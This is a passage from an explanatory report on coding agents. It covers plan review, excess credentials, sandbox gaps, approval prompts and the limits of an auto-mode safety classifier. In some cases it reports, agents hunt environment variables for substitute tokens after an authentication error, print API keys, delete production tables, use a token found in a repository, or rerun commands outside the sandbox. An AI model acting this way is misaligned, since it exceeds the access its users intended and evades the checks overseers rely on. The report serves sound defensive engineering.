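These correlations are limited evidence for reading before editing, because they compare only 19 agents, and those that wait longer to edit tend to run on better models. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and fixed 15% of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step and fixed 78% or 79%, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 would surely have fixed more bugs even if it had started editing sooner. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that each agent waited about equally long whether the bug needed a small fix or a large one. The data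 therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if the same agent waited longer.

The finding about run length is more secure. When different agents attempted the same bug, the successful ones took more steps on average (44 against 40). Each of the 19 agents did take more steps on the bugs it failed to fix, but that is because hard bugs take longer and defeat more agents. A supervisor shouldn't be reassured just because an agent finished quickly.

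Zhao and colleagues attribute only 3.7% of decisive errors to premature action, whereas it accounts for 11% of the complaints in the session logs. They gave each failure a single cause and attributed 30.7% to false premises, where the agent acts on an assumption it hasn't checked. That category is hard to distinguish from premature action.

An inspectable plan exposes this problem only if it lists what the agent has looked at. If the plan includes the line "I have read only the orders component", the developer knows to ask about the export feature.

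### Having the wrong plan

An agent can also read plenty of code and still choose the wrong approach. Twelve of the 500 bugs went unsolved by every agent, even though each reference fix changed at most ten lines in one file and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. The best agent on each bug found the right file in all twelve cases and edited it in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to poor architectural judgment, which usually meant treating a symptom in one part of the program when the cause was in another.

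One of these bugs was in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution internally. Saving a figure stored the doubled value, so each save and reload doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The reference fix takes three lines and restores the original value before saving. The best agent identified the doubling but spent 61 steps trying to prevent it and edited four files of display code. The benchmark's tests rejected the result. Such tests can be too strict about how a bug is fixed, but here the agent had clearly chosen a more roundabout repair.

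An inspectable plan would help most with this kind of failure. A plan such as "I will stop the display code from doubling the resolution" is short, and a matplotlib maintainer could object to it before the agent edited any of the four files. But someone who doesn't know the library would probably approve it.

False premises are harder to catch because many arise after the work has started. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent had to create a shared directory. It tried a command that runs programs with administrator rights, found that the command wasn't installed, and concluded that it lacked permission. It then created the directory in the wrong place. A plan written at the start wouldn't have contained this assumption, so for anyone to catch it, the agent would have had to stop, revise the plan and show it to someone again.

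### Losing a good plan

In other runs, the agent finds the right approach and then abandons it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs by seven models, two from OpenAI and five from the Qwen3 family, with the reference fix for each task. In two of the three harnesses, when the five more capable models failed on the main Python benchmark, the agent had edited the right functions but still produced a wrong fix in 60% to 69% of cases. Results in the third harness were less consistent.

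The researchers then sorted 914 such failures from one harness, SWE-Agent. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the right code but then undid or muddled its progress. In 266 of these runs, it edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final diff. In the other 97, it wrote something that resembled the reference fix and later overwrote or damaged it.

In five of those 97 runs, the agent at one point produced a fix identical to the reference, then lost it. Kim and colleagues submitted the five lost versions to the benchmark, and all passed. In another 25 runs the agent's fix came close to the reference, and in most of the rest it matched only in part. Agents therefore do sometimes destroy correct work, but proven cases are rare, and the 39.7% also includes many agents that never had a correct fix to lose.

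Overwriting a nearly correct fix had almost exactly zero correlation with run length, so it doesn't seem to happen because early decisions get buried under later output. Repeated, fruitless editing did become more common as runs grew longer. Kim and colleagues observed edits rather than intentions, so some agents that overwrote a fix may have written the right code without knowing it was right.

An agent can also drop a good approach before writing any code. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an implementation that meets a stated requirement, then commit to one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. In other cases the agent understands the requirement but writes code that doesn't meet it. Li and colleagues had one copy of GPT-5.6 Luna explain the requirements while another wrote the program. The first copy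 correctly said that malformed historical data should cause an error. The second wrote code that turned one kind of malformed data into an empty list and carried on. Across the nine models, between 6% and 8% of requirements were explained correctly but had code that failed.

In these cases, the developer would have approved a good plan, so reading it beforehand would not have exposed the problem. The plan becomes useful afterwards, when a reviewer can compare it with the diff. That comparison matters because users on Reddit complained far more often about agents that strayed from the expected course than about bad plans. A reviewer would notice an obvious departure, such as code that uses a cursor when the plan specified numbered pages, but might easily miss one malformed input.

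### Widening the scope

An agent widens the scope when it keeps going after finishing the task, or applies the task to more things than the developer meant. While adding pagination, for example, it might also replace the library that draws the table. If the agent intends to do this from the start, a plan that states the scope gives the developer a chance to refuse. If it decides to do this later, the reviewer can check the diff against the stated scope.

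Vague instructions make coding agents more likely to act on the wrong target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of infrastructure tasks modeled on real incidents. It varies how clearly the instruction states its purpose and target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the correct action the same. Ambiguity about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one. Cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect, so the agents do not seem to have become much more careful when more was at stake.

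A plan that names its target would expose many of these mistakes. Suppose a developer who means the test database tells an agent to "restart the database". If the agent's plan reads "restart the production database", the developer can stop the agent in time. The plan has to come before the action because a restart takes effect immediately, and reviewing a diff afterwards can't prevent it.

### When trying is better than planning

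For a small change that is easy to reverse, the agent may do better to make it and see what happens. The developer may not know whether she prefers numbered pages until she has clicked through them, and running the code will show whether the pages load quickly enough. A plan approved at the start also can't include requirements that emerge later. In the real Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 31% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation.

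Zhao and colleagues provide good evidence for the value of feedback. In their data, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before they passed the point of no recovery. In the website example, printing the name of the current directory would have revealed the problem at once, whereas a plan to enter the repository and build the site would have looked fine.

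Stronger models may also need less procedure. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared SWE-agent, which gives the model about 350 characters of instructions, with OpenHands, which gives it about 5,600 and prescribes a workflow from exploration to verification. The share of bugs fixed was 19 percentage points higher with OpenHands when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4 points higher when both used Claude 4 Sonnet. The two harnesses differ in other ways, and a prescribed workflow is not a plan that a person reads, so this is only weak evidence against planning, and experiments that add a plan are a better test.

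For high-risk changes, Microsoft recommends opening a pull request that at first contains only the plan, so that reviewers can approve it before the agent writes any code. It accepts the plan and the code together when the work is low-risk or easy to reverse.

The size of a change is a poor guide to which of these a team should choose. Although the pagination change touches ten files, it is on a branch, and anyone who opens the page can see whether it is right. The login fix changes one number, but Microsoft classifies login code as high-risk, and the outdated tests could not reveal the mistake.

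## Does planning first help?

Planning first may help an agent write better code, and it may let a person catch a mistake in the plan before the agent builds on it. In experiments from 2026, planning clearly improved the code that weak models wrote but had little or no benefit for strong ones. No person reviewed the plans, so these experiments can't show whether plans help people catch mistakes.

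### Who reads the plan, and when

Developers have four main ways to get a plan out of an agent.

| Arrangement | Who reads the plan, and when | Does the harness block edits until approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only planning mode | The developer, before the first edit | Usually |
| Written specification | The developer and anyone else with the file, usually before coding | Only if she combines it with a planning mode |
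| Task list kept during the run | The agent, at every step; the developer, if she is watching | No |
| Plan section in the pull request | The reviewer, before the merge | No, though GitHub can block the merge |

A read-only planning mode takes away the agent's editing tools while it plans. Google added one to Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, in March 2026. As Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) explain in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, the agent reads the code, asks the developer about her goals and then proposes a strategy. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the developer can then change the proposed plan in a text editor, send it back with comments or approve it. If she approves it, she also chooses whether to review each later edit or let auto mode take over.

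An agent in a "read-only" planning mode can sometimes still make changes. Claude Code still runs shell commands while it plans, usually after a classifier or the developer has approved them. In interactive terminal sessions where the developer has made it possible to bypass permission checks, neither that screening nor the firm block on edits applies. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes another coding tool's version, which removes file editing and the terminal but keeps every tool connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to outside services. If one of those tools can write to a database, the agent could presumably use it before anyone approves a plan.

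A written specification is a file that describes what to build and often how. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) discusses features with Codex, has it write specifications for the tricky ones, and gives those to a second model for criticism. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files in ten open-source repositories. Of these, 54 contained implementation steps, 46 named files or locations, and 40 covered testing. None of the study's six categories specifically covers assumptions, excluded actions or ways to undo the work, although a plan could mention these under another heading. One Salesforce repository supplied 66 of the files, so the sample is weak evidence about projects in general.

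A task list helps a supervisor less. In the default mode described in Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the agent starts implementing at once and can manage its tasks with a to-do list. The developer may see the list only as the edits happen, so a task list alone doesn't prevent the agent from acting without a plan. A plan section in a pull request doesn't prevent this either, unless the agent opens the pull request with only the plan in it, as Microsoft recommends for risky work.

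### Does the agent write better code?

The largest gains come from giving a weak model a stronger model's plan. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, inside Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model fixed 42.8% of the bugs with no plan, 48.2% when it first wrote its own plan of up to eight steps, 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between 54.2% and 56.0% with one from Claude Opus 4.5.

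Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gain to the quality of the plan, which seems too strong. The planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the small model began its own 100 turns, while the small model without a plan had only 100 turns in total. After reading that much code, the planner may already have found the bug and put the diagnosis in its plan. The gain therefore partly measures the effect of having a better model do the hard work of finding the bug.

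Measuring the gain from a model's own plan is a fairer test, although that gain also includes the effect of the extra exploration. It was 5.4 points in Claude Code but 1.4 and 1.8 points in two other harnesses. A gain of 1.4 points is seven bugs out of 500, which could easily be chance.

The same study also trained the small model on the planning phases of 576 successful runs. Afterwards, the model fixed 53.8% of the bugs without writing a plan and 53.2% with one. The training improved its results even when it wrote no plan, so better results don't necessarily come with a plan that a supervisor can inspect.

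Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested the task list. They built a harness in which the model writes a plan on its first turn, updates it as it works and sees it again on every turn. Then they removed the list and kept everything else the same. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Bugs fixed without list | Bugs fixed with list | Cost per bug attempted, without list | Cost per bug attempted, with list |
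|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

The change in success rate was statistically significant only for the smallest model. Without the list, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% when it had the list. For the two strongest models, the list mainly reduced testing after edits, and the 550B model's median run fell from 108 turns to 74. Fan and colleagues call that testing redundant because success barely changed, but they ran each task only once, so the small drops could be real. The pattern was similar on 89 command-line tasks, where the smallest model's success rate rose by 4.5 points and the two strongest models succeeded slightly less often at lower cost.

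### When a plan does harm

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) altered the agent's plan and analyzed 21,120 runs of the harness SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Under the standard plan, which is the same for every bug, the agent should find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. When the researchers deleted this plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which largely followed the same workflow without instructions.

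An incomplete plan was worse than none. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug without a plan, but they did so less consistently and fixed notably fewer bugs when given a plan that left out only that step. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out the final check, because it uses that check to find and repair its bad fixes. DeepSeek-R1 did worst with incomplete plans, but it produced malformed tool calls in hundreds of those runs, so its results are weaker evidence about planning.

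Adding sensible steps could also do harm. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to run the project's existing tests before anything else, DeepSeek-V3 got sidetracked fixing the test environment and solved fewer bugs. Asking for a summary of changes at the end made almost no difference to three of the four models. A pull request description may help the reviewer, but we shouldn't expect it to improve code the agent has already written.

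Even the standard plan sometimes prevented a fix. Across the four models, the agents fixed 96 bugs only when they had no plan, and 31 of these cases remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test for the bug and then keep changing the code to pass it. The login fix, which was written to satisfy an outdated test, went wrong in much the same way.

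*SlopCodeBench* by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models did worse with a plan-first prompt. In this benchmark, agents build 36 programs over 196 stages and must keep extending their own code. With the prompt, the share of stages that passed every test fell from 11.2% to 8.2% for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 10.7% to 9.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 14.8% to 8.2% for GPT-5.5. The cost per stage rose by roughly 3% to 15%, but the code was less repetitive and less of its complexity was concentrated in a few functions.

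Much of the decline may come from the prompt's style rules rather than from planning. Besides asking for a plan, the prompt told the agents to start with a simple solution, refactor it and obey a list of style rules. A second prompt with similar style rules and no planning step lowered the pass rate by 2.4 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the plan-first prompt.

None of these agents could find out what a client wanted just by planning. In Li and colleagues' freelance tasks, agents did better when they had to ask the client all their questions before coding than when they could ask at any time. That gain was larger than the gain from any plan in these experiments, but it depended on having someone who knew the answers.

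### Do agents keep to their plans?

Liu and colleagues score compliance from 0 to 1 by multiplying three numbers and taking the cube root. The first is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out in any order, the second is the share it carried out in the right order, and the third falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of steps that the plan didn't include. An agent that reads the code, edits it and stops has done two of the four standard steps, in order, with nothing added, so its score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63.

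Agents often departed from the plan, even when the harness repeated it every five steps. With these reminders, the average score on the bugs they fixed was 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.75 for GPT-5 mini, 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.92 for Devstral-small. The reminders still improved success for all four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as the conversation fills up with files and error messages, which would explain why repeating it helps.

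Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easy bugs, where the bug report already made the problem clear. Only two of the four models followed the plan significantly more closely on bugs they fixed than on bugs they didn't.

These scores don't measure whether an agent builds what a person approved. If a developer approves numbered pages and the agent builds infinite scrolling, it still scores a perfect 1 as long as it reads the code, writes a test, makes the change and checks it. The Reddit users who complained that agents had abandoned an accepted plan were describing this kind of departure, which the experiment wasn't designed to detect.

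Planning modes don't necessarily prevent an agent from departing from its plan either. In Claude Code, approving a plan ends plan mode and lifts its block on editing for all files, not only those in the plan. A developer who reviews each edit can still stop a departure, but one who switches to auto mode will probably notice it only in the diff, if at all.

Sometimes an agent has to depart from its plan because the plan is out of date. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that can call its planner again when a failed test reveals a deeper problem, two dependencies conflict or the scope changes. The agent decides whether a problem is serious enough to replan. Unless the harness shows the developer the new plan, she has approved only the old one, which the agent no longer follows. A strict lock can also leave the agent stuck in planning mode. An earlier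 version of the same system sometimes stayed read-only until somebody intervened.

### Two plans for one database migration

The terminal agent's plans have seven fixed sections: the goal, the context, files to modify, new files, steps, ways to verify the result, and risks. That is a good start, but a plan for a database migration, which changes the structure of stored data, also needs explicit assumptions, a list of actions the agent will not take, and a way to undo the change.

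Suppose the shop with 40,000 orders stores the customer's email address on each order, and a developer asks an agent to link orders to customer accounts instead. The agent could present either of these plans.

| Part | Vague plan | Useful plan | What the useful plan lets a reviewer catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Link orders to customers | Add a customer number to every order, including the 40,000 existing ones, by matching email addresses | She wanted to change only new orders |
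| Files | Update the relevant code | Add one migration file; change the checkout code to save the customer number instead of the email | The nightly invoice export needs the email and isn't on the list |
| Assumptions | None given | Every email on an order belongs to exactly one account | Guests can order without an account |
| Actions excluded | None given | Do not delete the email column; do not touch the production database | Any later command that does either |
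| Tests | Run the tests | On a copy of the real data, check that the number of orders is unchanged and that none lacks a customer number | Guest orders will fail this check |
| Way to undo it | None given | Remove the customer number column | New orders would then have neither an email nor a customer |

The useful plan contains several bad decisions, so the agent shouldn't carry it out as written. It is useful because a reviewer who knows the shop can find them in a minute or two. The vague plan would let her catch an agent that had completely misunderstood the request, such as one that planned to merge duplicate accounts, but it would not expose any of the mistakes in the last column.

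"Run the tests" is the most misleading line in the vague plan. If the project's test database contains only three invented orders, all from customers with accounts, the tests will pass without covering any guest orders. The useful plan specifies testing on a copy of the real data, which includes guest orders.

Neither plan protects against every error. If the agent writes a faulty query that links some orders to the wrong customer, every order still has a customer number and both counts are correct. Somebody would have to read the query or check a sample of orders to notice the error. The line about excluded actions gives the reviewer something to compare the agent's commands with, but it doesn't prevent an agent that has the production password from using that password.

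### Do people catch mistakes in plans?

Developers act as if reading plans is worth the effort. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they described drafting and refining plans with agents so they would have less code to review and repair later. Some reported that agents misread goals or overlooked constraints when a plan left too much out. One said, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed developers who saved plans to files and worked through them in small portions. One wrote a prompt or plan of 917 words and had the agent carry out an average of 2.2 steps per prompt.

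This evidence shows what experienced developers do and believe, but not how many mistakes they catch or miss. To measure that, researchers would have to plant errors like the guest orders in some plans, have people who know the project review those plans, and compare how many errors they find with how many a control group finds by reviewing only the finished code. The interviews and observations here don't make that comparison, and the benchmark experiments have no reviewers.

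People might review plans badly. A language model's plan tends to read fluently whether or not it is right, so a busy developer may skim it and approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as hypotheses for later work, that developers check requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and that demanding supervision leads them to approve code they don't fully understand. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers using the editor Cursor preferred reading diffs to reading the agent's explanations. Those explanations came with finished work, so the preference may not extend to plans, but it suggests that some reviewers would rather wait for the code.

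The controls can make it easier to approve a plan carelessly. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but when the approval prompt is open, the same keys approve the plan. But one plan is less tiring to judge than dozens of separate commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of only asking permission for individual actions.

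Approval also makes the developer wait. The effect on the computing bill is mixed. Task lists made Fan and colleagues' strongest models cheaper to run on bug fixes, but the plan-first prompt made Orlanski and colleagues' models more expensive. *RigorBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow good engineering practice, found that disciplined agents often used fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) even though they wrote plans and documentation. These figures leave out the time a person spends reading. For the login fix, reading one line about the 30-minute limit would take a few seconds. The migration plan would take longer, but a reviewer who skips it may have to reconstruct which customer placed which order.

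## Why do agents hold more access than they need?

Usually nobody picks a coding agent's passwords and tokens for its task. The agent gets most of them from the computer or account it runs in, which somebody set up earlier for a person or a different job. If any of them allow changes to the production database, the agent could make those changes even if its plan is to leave the database alone.

### Where the access comes from

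When a harness runs a command on a developer's laptop, the operating system treats it as the developer's own. In an example from UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, one typed request to fix a search bug starts six further processes, from a text search to the test suite, and each can open any file the developer can.

Some of those files contain credentials. Many projects keep API keys in a settings file, and developers usually keep their SSH keys, which log them in to servers and code hosts, in their home directories. Other keys are in environment variables, which are values that the shell passes to the programs it starts. Logging in to a cloud provider from the command line usually saves the login on disk too, so the next cloud command works without a password, whether the developer or the agent runs it.

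Developers can easily give an agent access to a key by accident. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four coding agents inside a container with almost no network access, but the test setup left the keys for four AI services in every agent's environment. In one run, the agent listed its environment variables and printed all four keys. No agent used another company's key.

Connecting an agent to tool servers adds more credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need credentials. Just over half (53%) rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which often work until somebody revokes them, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue narrower, temporary tokens. According to SecurityBrief, the documented setup for these servers often involves putting credentials in a configuration file, where an agent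 may be able to read them.

Agents that run in CI get a token from the workflow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions. Excess access is therefore an old problem that agents inherit. The paper argues that it has persisted because the people and programs that hold the excess hardly ever use it. An agent that tries one approach after another is more likely to use it.

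*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) uses the term "effective authority" for everything an agent can do with its tools, credentials and connections, except what enforced limits prevent. This can be far more than anyone meant to grant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Any token the agent finds that the service accepts is part of its effective authority.

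Counts of leaked secrets give some idea of how many keys are left in code and configuration files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted about 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also found 24,008 in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked, as *Agent Authenticator* notes. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all commits. GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets, and the comparison doesn't show that Claude Code caused the difference. People who use it may work on newer projects that connect to more services, and some of them will have pasted in the keys themselves.

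### A laptop with an administrator token

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing login tests on her laptop. The tests don't need the cloud, but the laptop holds a saved cloud login with administrator rights because she used it to repair a server that morning.

She could instead run the whole agent in a container, which is an isolated environment. The container would hold a copy of the project but nothing from her home directory, and it could connect only to the model provider, GitHub and the project's package registry. It would hold one GitHub token, which would expire after an hour and could write code and pull requests in a single repository.

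| The agent can | On the laptop as it is | In the container with the one-repository token |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Her other projects, SSH keys and saved logins; the company's cloud databases, backups and stored passwords | This project; this repository on GitHub |
| Change | Her files and shell settings; any repository she can push to; cloud servers, live data and other people's access rights | The copy of the project; branches and pull requests in this repository |
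| Delete | Uncommitted work in any project; production databases and their backups | The copy of the project; branches that no rule protects |

The middle column assumes that the company places no further restrictions on its administrators. Most of the column's entries come from the cloud token, so logging out of the cloud before starting the agent takes a few seconds and would remove the worst of them.

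The right-hand column doesn't make the agent better at the task. The agent can still change the session limit from 60 minutes to 30, push the change and open a pull request. It might also merge the pull request itself, because GitHub's permission to write code covers merging unless a branch rule requires someone's approval.

The one-hour limit is useful if the token leaks, for example by ending up in a log. Long-lived keys can remain dangerous for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

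### The same limits in a CI job

GitHub creates a token called GITHUB_TOKEN for each job in a workflow, and the token expires when the job ends. The least-privilege version that Microsoft recommends takes only a few lines in the workflow file. A job that only reads code, such as one that runs the tests or summarizes a change, needs this:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
```

A job that pushes a branch and opens a pull request needs this:

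```yaml
permissions:
  contents: write
  pull-requests: write
```

When a workflow lists any permission, GitHub sets nearly all the unlisted ones to "none", so neither job can edit issues or publish packages. The second job also requires an administrator to allow workflows to create pull requests.

Permission to write to "contents" is broad because it covers every unprotected branch as well as the agent's own. A team can avoid giving the agent this permission by splitting the work into two jobs. The agent runs in the first job, which has read-only access, and saves its change as a file. The second job, which contains no model, applies that file to a new branch and opens the pull request.

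These lines limit only GitHub's own token. If the workflow also passes a cloud key to the agent's job, the agent can do everything the key allows.

### "Do not touch production"

The developer with the cloud login might leave her laptop as it is and add "do not touch production" to her request. The instruction becomes part of the model's input and makes a production command less likely. But if the model requests one anyway and the harness runs it, the database doesn't receive the instruction and checks only whether the credentials permit the command. If the agent's database account has no write permission, a command that writes to the database fails regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

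Instructions are still worth writing, since Claude Code stayed within bounds in Qu and colleagues' experiment when the prompt stated what it could touch. But an instruction about production systems helps only if the agent realizes that it is working on one. Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test resource as one of the main causes of dangerous actions by agents.

Instructions can also conflict. Dhuri gave his four agents a 278-word rules file and measured how well they completed small programming tasks. One rule required idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request, and another required agents to do exactly what the task specified. The tasks didn't specify such keys, so the agents couldn't follow both rules. Three agents left the keys out, while Codex added them, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict,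 and the tests follow his own reading of the rules.

The same study compared the rules file with an enforced limit, a filter that used no model and blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Three of the agents worked on tasks that tempted them to do something forbidden, such as calling a destructive administrative function. In 90 runs with the filter, agents made forbidden requests in five, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked all 11 requests. In 45 runs with an irrelevant file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in seven, though the service itself refused three of them.

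Dhuri can't say how much the rules file reduced the attempts, because an error in his script put the filter in front of every run that should have tested the file alone. The one hint that the file helped is that OpenCode used an access token it found in the repository in all five runs without the file, but got that token through to the service in none of the five runs with it. Ten runs are far too few to settle the matter. The blocked requests are also weak evidence, since a filter set up with the forbidden addresses ought to block them.

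Some controls enforce a limit but still depend on a developer guessing what a command will do. She can set Claude Code to allow or refuse commands based on their text. If she allows "npm test", she also allows whatever the project's test script runs, and the agent may be able to edit that script. A sandbox, as Anthropic explains, restricts the running process, so its limits apply even when a command does more than its name suggests.

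Denying an agent a permission also requires keeping that permission out of every credential the agent can reach. An agent with a read-only database account and a cloud administrator token could gain write access by using the token to reset the database password.

### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox's protection depends heavily on its settings. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once the developer turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project and a few other folders, and they can't connect to a new internet address until a person or the automatic classifier approves it. But they can still read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the developer blocks those files.

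Claude Code's sandbox, like the one in Codex, covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, and so do tool servers on the same machine. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside, which needs no approval in the mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic documents a setting that closes most of these gaps, and recommends a container or virtual machine for anyone who wants one boundary around everything.

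Limiting only an agent's file access or only its network access is not enough. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out an SSH key it had read, while one with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Containment can still fail when both limits are in place. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its containment after failures at the boundaries and along network routes it had permitted.

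Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. The command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox swaps in the real value when the request goes to an approved address. The agent can't leak a credential it has never seen, but it can still use it, so a hidden administrator token gives the agent administrator rights at every approved address that accepts the token.

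### Keeping production behind another account

Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, describe three developers on one team who had switched off their coding agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. The developers' laptops also held credentials for the production database. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so no data was lost and the company didn't treat the deletions as incidents.

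The setup treated a scratch table the same as one full of customer records. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, with separate approval for temporary write access. Under that rule, both deletions would have needed approval. In this case, the check would have caused two interruptions and prevented no harm, which helps explain why teams remove such checks. The case is anonymous and its records are confidential, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

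Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that an agent never share its user's identity. A separate account lets a team cut the agent's permissions without cutting the developer's. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent fixing a failing test can't also rewrite the build pipeline. It also proposes issuing a new short-lived credential for each operation.

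These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence of how well they work in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that software which works out permissions from a request can misjudge the request's scope. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argues that evaluations should count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

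### Approving everything

With approval prompts, the agent keeps all its access, but a person has to judge each use of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as you would expect if frequent prompts wear people down. Developers working on real systems may be more careful, because the testers had no project of their own to lose.

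Many developers also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules cover any Python or JavaScript program. Such a rule permits almost anything, because an agent can write a short program to do whatever a direct command could do.

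Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They seem to respond more to a prompt about the whole approach than to one about a single command. This may be because they read plans more carefully, or because plans need changing more often.

### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands that no narrower rule has approved. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first runs a quick check that errs toward blocking, then reviews only the flagged actions more slowly and carefully.

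Anthropic first tested this arrangement on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

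In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both together would have raised the share to just 89.6%. But these commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, so the 52 real actions are a better guide to cases where an agent goes slightly too far.

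Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Almost all these figures come from the company that sells the product. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode as a whole let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many risky actions never reached the classifier because the agent carried them out by editing files in the project. The results also differ so much partly because the tests differ in difficulty, since an obviously destructive command is much easier to classify than a plausible one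 whose target the user never specified.

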